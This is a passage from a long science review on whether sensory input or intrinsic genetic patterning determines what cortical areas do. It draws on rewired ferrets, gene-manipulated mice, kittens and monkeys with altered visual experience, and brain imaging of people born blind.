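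The team also looked at horizontal connections, the long fibres that run sideways within the cortex. In V1 these mainly link cells that prefer similar angles. A tracer injected at one point travels back along the fibres and marks the cells that connect to it. The results of Sharma and colleagues place rewired A1 between the two normal areas on several measures:

| | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | Normal V1 |
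|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheels per mm² | no visual map | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Size of patches | largest | intermediate | smallest |
| Regularity of patches | lowest | intermediate | highest |
| Extent of connected region (mm) | 3.2 × 2.4 | 4.0 × 2.9 | 4.8 × 1.7 |
| Long axis of connected region | front to back | side to side | side to side |

In rewired A1, as in V1, the marked cells tended to lie in patches with the same preferred angle as the injection site, so the connections matched the map of preferred angles.

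The evidence for some entries in the table is stronger than for others. Rewired A1 clearly differs from normal A1 in the number and regularity of its patches, but the difference in patch size between rewired A1 and V1 does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The direction of the long axis is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the 1996 thesis, Angelucci described the connections in rewired A1 as more symmetrical than normal, with no consistent direction. The later paper reports a side-to-side direction like that of V1, but its measurements of length vary a lot from animal to animal.

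### Two comparisons in one experiment

The influence test, which compares rewired with normal A1, shows that the pattern of activity affected how A1 developed. The rewired A1 grew many smaller patches of connections instead of the broad bands found in a normal A1. If A1 had needed only some activity, whatever its pattern, the rewired A1 should have grown the broad bands too, which is why Sharma and colleagues call the effect instructive.

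The comparison of rewired A1 with V1 is harder to interpret because rewired A1 gets most of its input from W cells instead of X and Y cells. The evidence for this is that the redirected fibres conduct slowly, come from small cell bodies and branch like W cells, though Sharma and colleagues cite a later anatomical study from their own laboratory as a possible exception.

Supplying V1 with input from W cells alone would help to show whether the fibres or the auditory tissue made the map untidy. If V1 formed a tidy map from that input, the auditory tissue would be the more likely cause.

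The matching tuning is more impressive because both the fibres and the tissue were different, as Sharma and colleagues point out. But the change of fibres also makes the tuning harder to trace to the particular input that V1 normally receives. Many kinds of sensory cortex may develop sharp orientation tuning from many kinds of visual signal, as the simulations with sparse learning algorithms would suggest.

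Weliky and Katz reported the opposite combination in 1997. When they artificially stimulated the optic nerve of young ferrets, the cells of V1 became poorly tuned, but the orientation map looked normal. Together, the two experiments suggest that the tuning of single cells depends heavily on the pattern of activity, while the layout of the map depends more on the tissue. Sharma and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because the stimulation began late in development and may have been too crude to disturb the map.

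The redirected fibres change A1 a great deal, but it remains partly an auditory area. In Angelucci's early images, the visual cells formed large clusters within A1, surrounded by regions that did not respond to light. The rewired A1 also keeps some response to sound, though Georgia State University, where Sarah Pallas later ran a laboratory, reports that Yuting Mao and Pallas found this remaining hearing function impaired.

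### Does a rewired ferret treat light as sound?

An old idea in neuroscience is that each sensory area is a "labelled line", so that activity in it always produces the same kind of sensation. For example, if you press gently on a closed eyelid, you see flashes even though no light has entered the eye. On this view, any activity in auditory cortex should be heard as sound, so a rewired ferret should experience light as sound.

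Laurie von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets that had only one rewired hemisphere. Each hemisphere normally deals with the opposite half of the visual field, so the experimenters could choose which one received a light. In the version described in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard*, they first trained the animals to go left when a light appeared on the side that the normal hemisphere sees, and right when they heard a sound. When they then presented a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went left, although they should have gone right if they took it for a sound.

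This result alone would not have shown that the ferrets were using the rewired pathway, because the operation spares the lateral geniculate and they might have used the ordinary route from eye to V1. The experimenters therefore destroyed the lateral geniculate and the lateral posterior nucleus on the rewired side. Destroying the lateral posterior nucleus also removed the second visual route through which signals might have reached A1. These lesions had no significant effect on the animals' responses to light. Destroying the rewired A1 severely impaired those responses but left the responses to sound intact, presumably because the other hemisphere still had its auditory cortex.

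Mind Hacks concludes that the animals experience the light as visual. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the ferrets grouped the new light with other lights instead of with sounds, when those were the only two choices. This refutes the idea that the rest of the brain must always treat activity in A1 as sound. It doesn't show that input alone determines how the brain interprets a signal, because the animals had lived with the new pathway from birth, and the parts of the brain that receive the output of A1 had also developed with it.

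Von Melchner and colleagues also tested how well the ferrets could see through the new pathway. The animals could tell apart gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) with stripes of different fineness, but they could not resolve stripes as fine as those normal ferrets can see. Again, the shortfall could come from the W cells, the auditory tissue or the number of redirected fibres.

Frost and Métin found a similar result in the touch cortex of hamsters. After retinal fibres entered the touch region of the thalamus, cells in the primary and secondary touch areas of the cortex responded to light. The fibres kept some rough order as they spread through the thalamus, so neighbouring points on the retina tended to connect to neighbouring cells. The visual cells in the auditory and touch cortex resembled those of V1 in several respects. In 2000 Frost and colleagues reported that hamsters could use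 such surgically created pathways to distinguish visual patterns. This is harder than noticing a flash, because two patterns can contain the same amount of light and differ only in where it falls.

### A new function or an old one with new input?

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual interpretation of these experiments, that auditory cortex can become visual cortex. Their review questions many famous cases in which one part of the brain is supposed to have taken over the work of another. For real reorganisation, they require that an area receive a new input, that it perform a computation it does not perform in an ordinary animal, and that both changes affect the animal's behaviour. By this standard, a region that only responds more strongly to signals it already received has not reorganised.

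The ferrets come closer to passing than most of the cases in the review. Surgery gave A1 a new input, and A1 developed an orientation map, which is a new kind of response for it. The lesions show that the rewired A1 contributes to visual behaviour. But Makin and Krakauer point out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which doesn't require orientation tuning. A cell that fires whenever its part of the visual field brightens would be enough. They therefore think A1 may be doing a generic computation, signal detection, on an unusual input.

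Makin and Krakauer find support in the original paper, where von Melchner and colleagues suggest that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". In 1992, Roe and colleagues had similarly written that their results might point to shared circuits in different sensory areas. According to Makin and Krakauer, both A1 and V1 receive input from the thalamus in a middle layer, amplify it through cells that excite one another and sharpen it through inhibition between neighbouring cells.

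The animals did more than "signal detection", however. The ferrets also distinguished finely striped gratings from coarser ones, and the hamsters distinguished patterns. An animal that could detect only the presence of light would fail both tasks when the overall brightness is equal. The new pathway must therefore preserve some information about where light falls, and the animal must be able to use it.

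Makin and Krakauer's narrower point about orientation still holds despite this objection, at least for the ferrets. An animal could distinguish fine stripes from coarse ones using an array of cells with small round receptive fields, because such cells record where the light and dark areas are. In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train rewired ferrets to distinguish two gratings that differ only in the angle of their stripes, and then remove A1. If the ferrets could no longer tell the gratings apart, it would be much more likely that they use the orientation tuning that Sharma and colleagues measured.

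The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new computation. A cell might add up the signals from a row of cells in the thalamus and fire when the total is high enough. If the row receives its signals from a slanted line of points on the retina, the cell detects a slanted edge. If the signals come from neighbouring points along the cochlea, it detects a band of pitch. The cell does the same arithmetic in both cases but detects something different, so whether its function is new depends on whether it is described by its arithmetic or by what it detects. Both descriptions are accurate, and measuring the cell more precisely would not settle which one to use.

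The horizontal connections are harder to explain as an old circuit receiving new signals, because the wiring itself changed. A1 developed three times as many patches of connected cells as usual. A defender of the generic reading can reply that these connections grew by a general rule that A1 had all along, such as strengthening links between cells that are often active together. In a commentary on the ferret experiment, discussed by Mind Hacks, Nicholas Swindale similarly asked whether the processing behind different sensations is built into cortical areas or results from "a general purpose learning algorithm" that receives different inputs. On either reading, the cortex contributes something that the retinal signals do not contain.

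### Vision in an ordinary ferret's auditory cortex

Makin and Krakauer argue that in many apparent takeovers, an area is amplifying an input it always had. This could apply to the ferrets, because normal auditory cortex already receives some visual input. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (Bizley and King, 2009) reviews recordings from 1,024 neurons in 11 ordinary ferrets under anaesthetic. In the two primary auditory areas, A1 and the anterior auditory field, about a fifth of the neurons either responded to a flash of light or changed their response to a sound when a flash came with it. The proportion was 40 to 50% in higher auditory areas, and nearly three quarters in one area.

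This may not contradict the blank images that Sharma and colleagues obtained from the A1 of their two normal ferrets, because optical imaging pools the activity of many cells and might miss a scattered minority. Many of the visual effects that Bizley and King describe also appear only when a sound accompanies the light, and Sharma and colleagues showed their animals stripes without sound.

Bizley and King report tracer evidence that these signals may travel along a sparse set of fibres running directly from V1 to A1, mostly from the parts of V1 that deal with the edge of the visual field. In an ordinary ferret, vision may help the auditory cortex to locate sounds. When Bizley and King presented a light and a sound from the same place, just over half the neurons tested carried a different amount of information about location than they did with the more informative of the two signals alone.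 In two thirds of those neurons, the amount increased.

So the auditory cortex of a normal ferret already receives and uses some visual input. That weakens any description of A1 as a purely auditory area that the surgery converted. It might also help explain how the rest of the brain could make sense of visual signals from A1 so readily, although nobody has tested this directly.

Stronger visual input along the normal route to A1 is still a poor explanation for the rewired ferrets' behaviour. That route passes through V1, which depends on the lateral geniculate. After von Melchner and colleagues destroyed the lateral geniculate and the lateral posterior nucleus on the rewired side, the animals still responded to light, and they needed A1 to do so. The signals must have come mainly through the medial geniculate, the route opened by the surgery. The evidence from normal ferrets therefore supports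 Makin and Krakauer's general point that the senses mix early in the cortex, but it does not account for the effects of the new input.

Makin and Krakauer suggest a harder test, asking what would happen if retinal fibres supplied the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that lacks the typical structure of a primary sensory area. The rewiring experiments have used auditory and touch cortex, whose basic layout is already similar to that of V1. Sharp orientation tuning in the prefrontal cortex would show that visual input can have this effect even in cortex that differs more from V1. If no such tuning appeared, the ferret result would seem to depend on the similarity between A1 and V1.

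## Animal experiments that alter tissue, genes or early experience

The rewired ferrets are more surprising if A1 and V1 already differ before fibres from the thalamus reach them, because the retinal fibres would then have changed tissue that was developing into auditory cortex. If the young cortex is a uniform sheet, any part of it might become visual when visual signals arrive. Experimenters have studied this by moving pieces of cortex, altering the genes that pattern it and controlling what young animals sense.

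### A map in the tissue or in the fibres

*Generating the Cerebral Cortical Area Map* (Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori, 2003) describes two models that have dominated this research. In the protomap model, which Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988, the map of areas exists before the cortex does. Cortical neurons come from a layer of dividing cells deep in the embryo's brain. Different genes are active in different parts of that layer, and the new neurons keep their regional identity as they move straight outward to form the cortex.

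O'Leary proposed the protocortex model a year later in *Do cortical areas emerge from a protocortex?* In this model, the dividing cells produce a fairly uniform sheet, and later influences, above all the fibres from the thalamus, divide it into areas. One of O'Leary's examples is the long fibres that run from the cortex to the spinal cord. In a newborn rat, they come from all over the cortex, including the visual areas, whose neurons later lose the spinal branch but keep their others. By adulthood, the fibres come only from the areas for touch and movement.

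The models lead to opposite predictions. A piece of visual cortex transplanted into touch cortex should stay visual under the protomap model but become touch cortex under the protocortex model. Without fibres from the thalamus, areas should still form under the protomap model but not under the protocortex model. Neither scientist held the most extreme version of his model. O'Leary expected some regional differences from the start, and Rakic suggested that the thalamus helps determine where V1 ends.

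Pyramidal cells, which form the cortex's long-range connections, move straight outward, as the protomap predicts. An early study that labelled dividing cells with a virus seemed to count against the protomap, because some of their descendants drifted far enough sideways to scramble any map. Later work in rodents showed that most or all of the drifting cells are inhibitory neurons that come from a different part of the brain.

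### Visual cortex in the place of touch cortex

The touch cortex of rodents is a good place to test the models because its structure is easy to recognize. Cells in layer 4 form clusters called barrels, one for each large whisker, arranged like the whiskers on the face. Schlaggar and O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from fetal rats into the region of newborn rats' cortex where barrels would normally form. Thalamic fibres that carry touch signals grew into the grafts, and the visual tissue developed barrel-like structures.

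The outputs of transplanted tissue can change too. O'Leary reports that visual cortex moved to the motor region grew fibres to the spinal cord and kept them permanently. Motor cortex moved to the visual region also grew spinal fibres but lost them, and kept a connection to the superior colliculus, as visual cortex normally does.

In these transplants, two kinds of tissue received the same fibres and developed similar structures. This supports the idea that input can determine the outcome, and it comes close to a test of whether input alone is sufficient. But both tissues were rat cortex, and the grafts also received chemical signals from the tissue around them, so electrical signals may not fully explain the similarity.

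The result also depends on the age of the graft. According to Sur, visual cortex forms substantial connections with the touch region of the thalamus only if it comes from an embryo less than 16 days old. Tissue taken later is already committed to the visual thalamus. Sur gives an even earlier limit for spinal fibres, which visual cortex can form if surgeons move it to the front of the brain on day 12 but not on day 14. This is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's experiments, in which tissue from day 17 kept its spinal fibres. Both reviews agree that the new location has a large effect on young tissue, but disagree about the age at which that effect ends.

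McConnell and Kaznowski found a similar limit for single cells. The cortex forms its deep layers first, so they took cells from an animal that was producing layer 6 and transplanted them into one that was producing layers 2 and 3. Cells that had not yet finished copying their DNA settled in the host's layers 2 and 3. Cells taken later in the same division cycle went to layer 6, as they would have in the donor. Both groups had the same surroundings, so surroundings alone did not determine where a cell settled.

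O'Leary cautions that if transplanted tissue develops differently in an abnormal place, this shows that its fate was not fixed irreversibly, but the tissue may still have had a default. A right-handed person who injures that hand can learn to write with the left, despite having preferred the right before the injury. Likewise, the rewired ferrets' A1 could become partly visual even if it already had a strong tendency to become auditory.

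### Two touch maps from one set of whiskers

Another way to test the protomap is to change the signals thought to set it up. Cells at the front of the developing cortex release one of these signals, a protein called FGF8. Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001), in *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8*, used brief electrical pulses to insert extra genes into the cortex of mouse embryos, which then developed and were born normally. Extra FGF8 at the front enlarged the front areas and shifted the others backwards. A decoy receptor that binds and blocks FGF8 had the opposite effect, and the barrels moved into the front half of the cortex.

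They then added a source of FGF8 at the back, where there normally isn't one. Some of the mice developed extra barrels, which in several cases formed a separate second field. This field duplicated only part of the original. It resembled the region for the large whiskers and seemed to be its mirror image.

This experiment is an unusually clean test of whether sensory input is enough to determine the cortex's maps. The mice had the normal set of whiskers, and the thalamus seemed to have the normal number of whisker clusters. Researchers altered the cortex that received the signals, and a second, partial map formed in addition to the usual one. The input therefore did not determine how many maps formed or where.

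Input still seems to have shaped the contents of each map. Fibres from the touch region of the thalamus appear to supply the extra barrels. In preliminary work that Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori mention, destroying a whisker's root in a young mouse removed the matching barrel from both fields. O'Leary reports that mice bred to have extra whiskers grow extra barrels, provided enough nerve fibres supply the additional whisker. So the gene signals determine where the cortex makes a touch map, and the whiskers determine which barrels it contains.

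In mice, the activity level of the gene Emx2 determines the size and position of the primary visual cortex (V1), according to *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling between related cortical primary and higher*. Emx2 controls other genes and is most active towards the back and middle of the developing cortex.

The early arrangement of thalamic fibres is at least partly independent of the cortex's map. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori describe mice with about 80% less FGF8 activity, in which the pattern of active genes had shifted by birth but the fibres still arrived in nearly their normal arrangement. In other mutants, the fibres had shifted although the gene pattern was normal. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori suggest that landmarks along the route guide the fibres at first, and that signals in the cortex guide them after birth. If so, the cortex and the fibres each start with a rough map,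 and the two maps align later.

### Areas that form without thalamic fibres

Under the protocortex model, a cortex without thalamic fibres should stay uniform. Miyashita-Lin, Hevner and colleagues tested this in mice that lack the gene Gbx2 (*Early neocortical regionalization in the absence of thalamic innervation*, 1999). The thalamus of these mice does not develop properly, and its fibres never reach the cortex. They examined four genes that are normally active only in particular regions of the cortex, and all four were active in their usual pattern.

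This refutes the strict protocortex model for the first, broad division of the cortex. It is much weaker evidence about finished areas, because the mice die at birth, before barrels or adult patterns of connection would have formed. *The effects of lifelong blindness on murine neuroanatomy and gene expression* reports that when mice lose their thalamic fibres through a more selective genetic change, patterns of gene activity change in V1 and the touch cortex, and the boundaries between areas become less distinct.

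The fibres seem to matter most in making a primary area different from its neighbours. Some parts of the thalamus, such as the lateral geniculate, relay signals fairly directly from a sense organ. When researchers remove these parts genetically, the primary areas take on the molecular and functional properties of secondary areas, according to *Building thalamic neuronal networks during mouse development*. The tissue still becomes sensory cortex, but not the first stage of processing for a sense.

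In an older experiment on macaque monkeys, removing the eyes before birth similarly reduced the size of V1 but left much of its internal structure unchanged. Surgeons removed both eyes of fetuses in the third month of pregnancy. The lateral geniculate lost about half its neurons, and V1 ended up with about half its usual number. O'Leary argues that the missing part of V1 had turned into the neighbouring visual area, with that area's layers and connections, rather than dying. The remaining V1 had never received a signal from an eye, yet its layers had normal thickness and cell density, and it had V1's characteristic pattern of receptors.

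Recent work puts more weight on early differences but still gives the fibres a role. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (2021) found a partial protomap in human fetuses. Gene activity differed between the front and back ends of the cortex, but the dividing cells showed little sign of the many areas that later form between those ends. *Lhx2 Regulates Distinct Dendritic Architecture of Pyramidal Neurons across Primary Sensory Areas* (2026) reports that pyramidal cells in different sensory areas acquire different shapes and electrical properties early in life and keep them as adults. It identifies the gene Lhx2 as a key regulator of these differences.

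### Activity that the embryo generates

Nerve fibres carry signals long before there is anything to sense. In mice, waves of activity spread through the thalamus from about the fourteenth day after conception, passing through channels that connect cells directly. In slices of brain tissue, the waves for touch and hearing stop around birth, and those for vision about two days later. Waves from the retina begin before birth and continue until the eyes open, at around twelve days of age. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that alter these waves.

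More frequent waves in one part of the thalamus enlarge the cortical area that it supplies. This helps explain why removing a mouse embryo's eyes makes its whisker barrels grow larger. After the removal, waves in the touch region of the thalamus become more frequent and its fibres branch more. The change begins before the animal has had any chance to use its whiskers, so greater reliance on them, the usual explanation for such changes, cannot have started it.

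The waves also affect the layout within a cortical area. Disturbing retinal waves after birth makes the map of the retina in V1 less precise. Antón-Bolaños and colleagues found that thalamic waves in the embryo shape the map of the body in touch cortex.

Retinal waves help determine which sense a cortical area serves. In a mouse embryo, touching the whiskers activates V1 as well as touch cortex, because the signals travel through the superior colliculus to the visual part of the thalamus. Once the first retinal waves arrive, circuits in the superior colliculus change, and touching the whiskers activates only touch cortex. When Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues blocked those first waves, or removed the fibres from the retina, the two senses did not separate on time. V1 becomes visual partly because retinal signals reach it, as the ferret experiments would suggest, but in a normal mouse these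 signals start before birth, without light.

A retinal wave makes neighbouring cells fire together and distant cells fire at different times. Visual scenes have a similar regularity, because neighbouring points tend to be alike. A young cortex can therefore learn which retinal cells are neighbours before the eyes receive any light, using activity that the animal generates under genetic control. In neural network terms, the genes help provide the first training data as well as the network's initial design.

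Some circuits may not need even this kind of practice. In the 2024 experiment, a drug blocked neural activity in zebrafish larvae for their first six days of life. When the drug wore off, most of the larvae could swim along with a moving pattern almost at once. This doesn't conflict with the findings in mammals, because fish have no six-layered cortex. Sur reports that blocking electrical activity weakens both the tuning of single cells in V1 and the clustering of the connections between them. Such a block shows only that activity has to be present, but the experiments on retinal waves suggest that its pattern matters as well.

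### Stripes, squints and closed eyes

After an animal's eyes open, experimenters can change the statistics of what it sees while leaving the sense itself intact. The best-known case is kittens raised among stripes of a single orientation. The cortical columns for that orientation expanded, so some cells that would have preferred other orientations must have changed their preference rather than fallen silent.

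Frank Sengpiel and colleagues mapped the columns in 1999 and found that the angle the kittens had grown up seeing occupied up to twice as much of V1 as the angle perpendicular to it. But angles the kittens had never seen still occupied a large part of the area. If the input had fully determined the map, those angles should have occupied almost none of it.

Misaligning a kitten's eyes to give it a squint changes the input more subtly, because each eye still sees normal scenes but the two images no longer match. Nearly every cell in V1 then comes to respond to only one eye, and the ocular dominance columns become more sharply separated and change their spacing. In a normal cat, horizontal connections link columns that respond best to similar angles, whichever eye drives them. In a cat with a squint, the linked columns also respond to the same eye. Sur concludes that V1 uses the correlations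 between signals to organise these connections. The connections still link columns with similar angles, perhaps because the squint doesn't change the regularities within each eye's image.

Closing one eye greatly changes how much of V1 that eye controls, but has much less effect on the layout of preferred angles, called the orientation map. If experimenters close an eye after this map has formed, the map for that eye deteriorates. When they open that eye and close the other, the original map returns precisely. The eye that stayed open might have preserved the pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that the layout is inborn. A better test is to raise cats with one eye closed at a time, alternating eyes so that the two never see together. The two eyes still develop matching maps. Shared visual experience can't explain the match, although shared activity before the eyes opened might.

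The visual cortex still needs vision to develop fully. Orientation tuning sharpens with experience, and closing both eyes prevents the horizontal connections of cats and ferrets from becoming more precise.

Timing matters for touch as well. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice lost the input from some of their whiskers either on the fourteenth day after conception or at birth. Only the earlier loss permanently changed how the barrel field was divided. Both groups lacked input from the same whiskers from birth onwards, so the difference came from a few days in the womb, when the cortex was less mature and the mice had nothing to explore with their whiskers.

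### Monkeys raised without faces

Orientation is a simple feature that almost any image contains. Faces are a more demanding case, because an animal can see a varied world without faces. In ordinary monkeys, certain patches of visual cortex respond more to faces than to other things, and these patches are in roughly the same places in every animal.

In 2008, Yoichi Sugita reported on infant monkeys raised for 6 to 24 months without seeing any faces, because their human carers wore masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they preferred them to pictures of other objects. They could also tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey, so this ability did not depend on having seen faces. Sugita then let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month, and this exposure specialised the ability. The monkeys were then good at distinguishing faces of the species they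 had seen but had trouble with the other.

Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2017. They also raised monkeys without any sight of faces, then scanned their brains. The monkeys had normal maps of the retina and normal patches for other categories, such as hands, but no face patches. Unlike control monkeys, they did not look at faces more than at other things.

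The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Sugita did not scan the monkeys' brains, and an animal without face patches might still tell two faces apart by its general ability to recognise shapes. This difference can't explain why one group preferred to look at faces and the other didn't. Both studies involved few animals, and whether monkeys have an inborn interest in faces remains open. The evidence that face patches need experience with faces is stronger, because the scans found other patches in the same animals.

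Arcaro and colleagues also propose an explanation for why the patches normally appear in the same places. Monkeys are born with a rough map of the retina throughout their visual cortex. If young monkeys look straight at faces, images of faces will keep reaching the parts of the map that serve the centre of gaze, and face patches will form there. On this account, the cortex needs an inborn map and a habit of looking at faces, but no inborn template of a face. A monkey that turns its eyes towards a face is also choosing its own training examples, which makes it hard to treat the input as separate from the animal. People born blind are a difficult case for this explanation because they have never looked at a face.

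### Deaf cats and blind rodents

When an animal loses a sense altogether, the cortex that served it still receives signals from other sources. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes hamsters that lost both eyes at birth, in which 63% of the neurons tested in V1 responded to sound. New fibres had grown from the auditory midbrain to the lateral geniculate, while the connection from there to V1 was unchanged. This is nearly the reverse of the rewiring in the ferrets, and it happened without cutting the auditory pathway.

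Blindness does not always have this effect. In a strain of mice that never develops eyes, sound strongly activates cells in V1, and similar new fibres reach the lateral geniculate. Ordinary mice that lose their eyes at birth don't develop those fibres, and the same study found no such activation in them. Both kinds of mouse are blind from birth, but the ordinary mice had retinal activity before birth, which may have been enough to keep the auditory fibres out. The two strains also differ genetically, so the comparison can't show that retinal activity was the cause.

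Researchers have known since the 1970s that sight or touch can activate the primary auditory cortex (A1) in cats born deaf. Stephen Lomber, Alex Meredith and Andrej Kral showed in 2010 that such signals can be useful. Their deaf cats were better than hearing cats at locating lights at the edge of the visual field and at detecting slow movement. The researchers then temporarily switched off parts of the auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling the posterior part removed the advantage in locating lights, and cooling the dorsal part removed the advantage in detecting movement. Each time, the other advantage remained.

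In hearing cats, the posterior part of the auditory cortex helps to locate sounds. In the deaf cats it did a similar job with a different sense, helping to locate things by sight. If visual input alone determined what the tissue did, there would be no obvious reason for this job to fall to the region that normally locates sounds. The most likely explanation is that the region's existing connections, for example to areas that control turning the head, made it more useful for one visual task than for another. Some of those connections may have carried visual signals all along, since the auditory cortex of hearing cats and ferrets receives a little visual input.

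## People born blind: visual areas that keep their usual specialisation

In people born blind, the visual cortex develops from ordinary human tissue but gets little or none of its usual input. Comparing it with the visual cortex of sighted people is therefore a natural experiment on the influence of visual input. If an area ends up doing the same job in both groups, it can develop that role without sight. It may still need experience from other senses, because people born blind have spent their lives listening to things and handling them.

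Comparing blind and sighted people isolates the effect of visual input less cleanly than an experiment would. Many blind participants lost their sight to retinopathy of prematurity, a retinal disease of babies born too early, so they differ from most sighted people in being born early as well as in being blind. Some can tell light from dark. Most participants probably had an active retina for part of their time in the womb, and its waves of activity may have begun to organise the visual cortex. People born without eyes presumably never had these waves, but very few are available to study.

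### What a brain scan can show

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the oxygen content of blood. When neurons become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood reaches them within a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into blocks called voxels, often about 3 mm across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Researchers can compare an area's average activity between conditions. They can also train a classifier, a program that learns to guess what the person was hearing or touching from the pattern of activity across voxels. Suppose footsteps raise activity by one unit in half of an area's voxels and lower it by one unit in the other half. The average doesn't change, but a classifier can detect the footsteps.

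Neither method shows that the area contributes to what the person does, because it might receive signals from elsewhere that have no further effect. To show that it does contribute, researchers have to disturb the area and see whether performance suffers, as Lomber and colleagues did when they cooled the auditory cortex of deaf cats. Results from sighted people are also harder to interpret, because sighted people may picture whatever they touch or hear, and imagining something can itself activate visual areas.

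### Motion by ear and by touch

A region called hMT+, towards the side of the visual cortex, responds strongly when sighted people see something move. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Reveals Auditory Motion Information in MT+* (Strnad, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) examined how it responds to sound in 10 people born blind and 20 sighted people. Participants judged whether sounds were approaching or receding. Some sounds were footsteps and others were tones, which give a weaker impression of movement.

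In the blind participants, hMT+ as a whole responded more to footsteps than to tones. In the sighted participants, its activity fell below the resting level and did not differ between the two sounds. But in both groups, a classifier could distinguish footsteps from tones using activity from hMT+, though not using activity from V1 and its neighbours.

Strnad and colleagues suggest that weak signals about sound reach hMT+ in everyone and grow stronger when vision doesn't compete with them. *Against cortical reorganisation* describes a comparable change in mice after a stroke destroyed the barrel for one whisker. Cells in neighbouring barrels that already responded to that whisker began responding more strongly, but only when experimenters plucked all the other whiskers. No additional cells began responding to that whisker.

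Comparing footsteps with tones does not isolate movement, because footsteps also suggest a person walking. Jiang, Stecker and colleagues (2016), in *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing*, avoided this problem by using the same bands of noise and changing only whether they seemed to travel left or right. Activity in hMT+ differed between the two directions in seven people who had been blind since birth or early childhood, but not detectably in 11 sighted people or in four who had lost their sight as adults. The groups are small, but the result suggests that hMT+ becomes sensitive to the direction of sounds only if vision is missing early in life.

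The same study found the opposite in the right planum temporale, a part of the auditory cortex that processes moving sounds. Jiang and colleagues could tell a sound's direction of motion from activity there in sighted people, but not in early blind people. They think areas may compete for a role, and that early blindness lets hMT+ take over this one. If so, hMT+ keeps its specialisation in motion, but visual and auditory areas divide the work differently.

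Experiments with touch give similar results. In one that Strnad and colleagues describe, movement across the skin activated the front of hMT+ and suppressed the back in sighted people, but activated the whole region in people born blind. Jiang and colleagues list several studies that found hMT+ responses to heard or felt motion in sighted people, and several that found none.

### Faces and places without pictures

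Sighted people have patches on the underside of the visual cortex that respond most to particular categories of things they see. The fusiform face area responds most to faces, and the parahippocampal place area to scenes such as streets and rooms. These patches are in nearly the same places in everyone.

Van den Hurk and colleagues (2017), in *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex*, played sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects to 14 people born blind. The face sounds included laughing and chewing. Twenty sighted people heard sounds from the same categories and saw visual examples. The researchers could predict which category a sighted person was looking at from the patterns of brain activity that the sounds produced in the blind participants. The result held in the participants born without eyes.

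This is a demanding test because the sound of chewing and the sight of a face share almost nothing except their category. The sounds also produced distinguishable patterns in V1 and A1, but in those areas they did not match the patterns produced by sights.

A match between patterns still doesn't show what an area is doing. Saccone, LNU and Bedny (2024, *In blindness, PPA-like responses to scene sounds are driven by stronger deactivation*) played some of the same scene sounds to 15 people born blind. As before, the place area responded more to sounds such as breaking waves than to sounds such as laughter. But the scene sounds did not raise its activity above the resting level on either side of the brain. The difference arose because laughter and similar sounds lowered the activity more. Exploring models of scenes by touch also had little effect. These results come from a conference poster,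 and other laboratories have reported that touching scenes does activate the place area in people born blind. Even so, the poster's results weaken the claim that the area recognises places in this group.

The evidence for faces is more direct. For *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity* (2020), Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues put 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a turntable so that people could handle them inside the scanner. They tested 15 people born blind and, according to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, 15 sighted people. In individual blind participants, a patch in the usual location of the face area responded more to faces than to the other objects. MIT News' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* reports that this response was about as strong as when sighted people touched the faces,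 but weaker than when sighted people looked at them.

The same study tested two explanations for why the face area is always in the same place. One is that the area prefers curved shapes, but in blind participants it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes. The other, from Arcaro and colleagues, is that its location depends on the habit of looking straight at faces, but the blind participants had never looked at a face.

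The face area may nevertheless be less specialised in blind people than in sighted people. *Visual experience contributes to separation of face and language responses* (2024) compared responses to faces and language in 20 people born blind and 28 sighted people. The blind participants touched faces, read Braille and listened to speech, while the sighted participants did similar tasks by eye. In sighted people, faces and written words activated separate parts of the left ventral cortex. In blind people, the responses to faces and language overlapped. Ratan Murty and colleagues could not have detected this overlap, because they compared faces with hands, chairs and mazes, not with language. In another group of 12 people born blind, *Visual experience is necessary for dissociating face and language processing* found that the usual site of the face area responded more to language than to any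 other sound tested.

### Braille in the word area

Sighted readers have a small region in the left ventral cortex, the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a special area for it. Experience clearly shapes the region. *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization* describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which the region responded more to Hebrew words in people who read Hebrew than in people who didn't.

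Reich and colleagues reported in 2011 that Braille words activated this region in eight blind readers. According to Scientific American's *Reading Braille Activates the Brain's Visual Area*, they concluded that the brain processes words in the same way whether people read them by sight or by touch.

Reading Braille involves processing language as well as recognising letters, and parts of the visual cortex of people born blind respond to speech. *The role of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex in speech processing* (2023) suggests that this region may join the language network before a blind child learns Braille. Its activity during Braille reading could then reflect the meaning or sound of words, while other areas recognise the letters.

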